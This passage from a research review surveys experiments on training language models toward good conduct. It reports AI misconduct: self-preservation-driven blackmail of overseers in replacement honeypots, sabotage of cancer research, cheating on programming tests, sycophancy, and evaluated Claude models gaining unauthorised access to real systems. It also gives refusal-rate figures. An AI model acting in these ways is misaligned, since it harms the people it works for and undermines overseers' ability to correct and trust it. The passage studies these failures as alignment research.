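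Before this fine-tuning, each copy was trained on a different set of synthetic documents about its "model spec", a description of how the model should behave. One spec attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to attachment to America. After identical fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the values less strongly. The documents in effect specified which of several rules the demonstrations were meant to teach. The results are averages over four training seeds.

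Li and colleagues then tried the method on honeypots in which an email agent learns that its company may replace it. The spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means. The demonstrations were single exchanges with a user, far simpler than the email task.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
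| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. The advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations grew. For Qwen3, enough demonstrations with written reasoning brought misconduct close to zero without any documents. The spec also dealt directly with self-preservation, the motive that the honeypots exploit, which made the test less distant from training.

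Anthropic used a broader set of documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on synthetic articles, podcasts and essays about the constitution, together with stories in which an AI system behaves admirably. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI, by contrast, found that stories of good conduct gave no consistent benefit in realistic tests once a model had gone through reasoning training with no safety component. The documents, models and later training all differed, so it isn't clear which of them explains the conflicting results.

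### Tools that the model never needed

Some useful variation is in features that should not affect the right response. For example, a harmful request is still harmful if the model has a calculator. Most of Anthropic's older training tasks for harmlessness had a harmful request, a short system prompt or none, and no tools. Kutasov and colleagues kept the users' messages but added tool definitions and made the system prompts longer and more varied. Some of the new prompts described circumstances that seemed to make the request acceptable. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present.

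Mixing these tasks with the old ones made performance on the honeypots improve faster during reinforcement learning. The researchers call the effect small but significant. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. An irrelevant tool definition may help in the same way as a photo of a cow on an unusual background, by contradicting a rule the model could otherwise learn, in this case "refuse only in plain chats".

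Claude Sonnet 4's good behaviour also depended partly on an incidental detail. In a honeypot about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI system in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude.

Robotics researchers have long used a similar method, called domain randomisation. They train a robot's control system in a simulator while varying details such as textures, lighting and the positions of objects. A simulator never matches the real world exactly, but if training covers enough variation, the system may treat the real world as one more version of the simulator. The flight system that Herd cites is an example.

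The method requires someone to decide what to vary. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied this choice with photographs from fixed wildlife cameras. The habitat behind an animal helps identify its species, since a wild elephant is much more likely in a Kenyan savanna than in a Guatemalan forest, but the exact arrangement of trees does not. The researchers cut animals out of the photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, either from any camera or only from cameras that had also recorded that species. Restricting the cameras in this way varies the trees but roughly preserves the habitat. They did the same with recordings of birdsong, pasting calls onto background noise from any region or only from the same region.

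The scores below run from 0 to 100 and give every species equal weight.

| Data and variation | Familiar cameras or microphones | New cameras or microphones |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife: none | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| Wildlife: any background | 47.1 | 34.7 |
| Wildlife: only backgrounds where the species occurs | 50.2 | 36.5 |
| Birdsong: none | 70.0 | 27.8 |
| Birdsong: noise from any region | 76.0 | 33.7 |
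| Birdsong: noise from the same region | 75.6 | 37.8 |

On birdsong, the two kinds of variation performed almost equally on familiar microphones, but keeping the region fixed did 4.1 points better on new ones. A developer who chose between them using ordinary held-out recordings would have picked the wrong one. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the stain colour in tissue images when fine-tuning CLIP, a large pretrained image model. The varied images were redundant for familiar hospitals, where accuracy went from 99.5% to 99.4%, but gave a small benefit on a new hospital, where accuracy rose from 96.0% to 97.1%.

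A linear model explains why more photographs from the same cameras would not have the same effect. Suppose p features vary between cameras, training covers D cameras, and D is smaller than p. Let E be the extra error of a model that ignores all p features, compared with the best possible linear model. A model trained without added variation then has an expected extra error of at least

E × (1 − D/p)

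even with unlimited pictures from each camera. With five useful features, 500 misleading ones and 50 cameras, this is about 90% of E. Randomising all 505 features gives an error of exactly E, because the model loses the useful ones as well. Randomising only the 500 misleading features leaves five to learn, and once there are enough cameras for that, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D.

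The length of a system prompt should rarely affect whether a language model treats a request as acceptable, but the prompt's content sometimes should, such as a statement that the users are hospital pharmacists. If developers vary such details at random without changing the response, they may train the model to ignore information that should affect its response.

### Rewards for beneficial traits

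OpenAI tested broader training examples with closer control over the data. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes synthetic conversations, each designed to call for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. In one, a manager wants to update the software on 620 warehouse robots, most of them in use, so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response, which determined the reward.

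The researchers replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. They then varied what went into the 5%.

| Conversations in the 5% | What the reward favoured | Result compared with the usual training |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 domains | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 independent tests |
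| Health only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 tests outside health |
| All except health and science | Beneficial traits | Better on health and mental-health tests |
| All 12 domains | General helpfulness and following instructions | No significant gain on any of 10 tests |

In the main comparison, the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the 53 differences were significant improvements and three were significant declines. The most striking run was confined to health yet improved conduct in programming. On one of the tests that used programming problems a model could pass only by cheating, the share of good outcomes rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. On a more general test of misalignment, however, the gain of 3.7 points was not significant.

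The added conversations did not reduce the model's ability. The main model scored 4.7 points higher than the comparison model on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on software engineering. It also refused more often, in 23.9% of the alignment tests compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and in 2.7% of everyday chats compared with 1.5%. Refusals can't explain the whole improvement, because the main model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

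A model might also score well because it recognises that it is being tested. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real conversations, which should be harder to recognise as tests, and the model did better on 14 of them. The average gain on these 16 tests was only 3.6 points, so the gain on all 53 may overstate the benefit for ordinary users. The error bars reflect the choice of test questions, but not how much the results would change if OpenAI repeated the training.

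Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that tests on different subjects may depend on the same underlying tendency. For example, admitting that a medical claim has no source and admitting that a program does not work both require honesty. If the health conversations and the programming tests do depend on the same tendency, that would help explain why such a narrow set of situations had such broad effects.

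### When added alignment data did not help

A few hundred good examples may not offset the effect of training on harmful ones. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, which can cause emergent misalignment. They wanted the model to learn to give this advice without misbehaving more widely, as a controlled version of teaching a model something that is useful in one context but unsafe elsewhere. To protect its general conduct, they mixed in about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless responses.

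The mixture did not protect the model, and its general conduct was slightly worse than without the added examples. Giving those examples more weight improved its conduct but interfered with the medical task. (Even a mixture that works on standard questions can leave the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found.)

The same 300 examples were more useful in another form. Instead of training the model to reproduce the responses, the researchers minimised

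loss on the task + β × (change in the model's predictions on the alignment examples)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Each example constrains the model more than an ordinary training example would, because the penalty compares the model's probabilities for all possible next words with those of the original, well-behaved model, rather than rewarding one particular next word. This gave one of the best trade-offs between the task and general conduct, but did not remove the trade-off. It works only if the original model already behaves well on the added examples.

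The choice of examples also mattered. A larger and more varied safety dataset protected the Qwen model better than the 300 examples. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training data, users asked the model to confirm their answer, which was always right. The model learned to agree with wrong answers too, including on medicine and capital cities. Adding examples of correcting users about capital cities did not fix this on divisor problems; only examples of correcting wrong divisors did. The results varied widely across six training seeds, so the ranking of methods in this experiment is uncertain.

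In a toy task, extra training examples corrected a model more broadly when they covered five different words instead of one. Azarbal and colleagues taught a model to name a colour from the position of a point and an accompanying word. They then reversed the colours for words such as "happy", and accuracy on every other category dropped to zero. Adding 20 examples with one word from another category usually corrected the model for that word and little else. With five words from the same category, accuracy also began to recover in some categories missing from the added data. Words such as "sad" recovered slowest, probably because they are similar to the words whose colours had changed.

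These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, where training on advice to users improved the model's conduct in a very different situation. However, Azarbal and colleagues' other training data taught the unwanted behaviour, whereas Claude's misconduct probably came from a gap in its training. Examples from a distant subject may be enough to fill such a gap but too weak to counteract data that directly teaches the unwanted behaviour. The models also differed greatly in size, and the 300 general-purpose responses had not been through a rewriting process like Anthropic's.

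### Wider coverage or better reasons

Extra examples might improve behaviour on shifted inputs because they cover more kinds of situation, or because their responses make it clearer why one action is better than another. We can't separate these explanations by comparing the 3 million tokens of advice with the 85 million tokens of dilemmas, because the two datasets differed in both the situations and the way Claude wrote the responses.

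Experiments that hold the situations fixed are more informative. Better responses lowered misconduct from 15% to about 3% in Anthropic's dilemmas, and from 19% to about 1% in the advice set. Moving from dilemmas to advice changed the rate by only 2 to 4 points when the responses were of roughly comparable quality. This suggests that the quality of the responses mattered more than the type of situation, although the comparison is rough because the dilemma sets had about ten times as many tokens as the advice set and the researchers improved the responses in different ways.

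OpenAI's run with a reward for general helpfulness supports the same conclusion. The model was trained on all the same situations but did not improve significantly, so exposure to them was not enough. But that experiment changed which behaviour training rewarded, so it does not show that explaining the behaviour helped.

The Anthropic comparison has a similar weakness. In one sample, the improved response describes a plan to document a flawed performance measure and object to it through proper channels. The plain response from another scenario only rules out sabotage. The first kind of response contains a constructive alternative as well as a reason, and training on either might account for the benefit.

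Li and colleagues came closest to isolating reasons. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added explanations of the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules to cover more cases. The two longer specs had the same length, and the researchers used the same amount of training data for all three. Both additions reduced misconduct in the honeypots. Explanations worked better against one particular failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

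| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

Coverage therefore has some value of its own. The unused tools also support this, since only the setting of the users' requests changed. Reasons appear to help further because they narrow down the rule that a response is meant to illustrate. A refusal to blackmail Kyle fits "never use an affair as leverage" and many other rules. If the response explains that an agent should not coerce the people who oversee it, fewer rules fit, and those that remain also apply to situations without an affair.

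A model can still learn to state the reason for a behaviour without acting on it, as in Baines and colleagues' charter experiment. Developers who add explanations therefore have to test what the model does, not only whether it can repeat the explanations.

### How far the improvements reach

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude agents search for training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). The agents normally tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each problem, and the resulting methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen. When the agents targeted only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Larger training sets did not improve scores.

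In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The examples came from simple templates and public datasets, so elaborate reasoning may not always be necessary. But Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and chose the best by its score on the same audit, which can exaggerate the gain. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the result applies to alignment as a whole.

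Anthropic's more recent assessment is less optimistic than *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since *Teaching Claude Why* also found that most of the obvious training sets did little and that success depended on details of how Claude wrote the responses.

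Good behaviour in honeypots also does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. By May 2026, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, which never chose the harmful option in its honeypot tests. That summer, Claude models being evaluated without their usual cybersecurity safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, which is close to what the honeypots were designed to detect.
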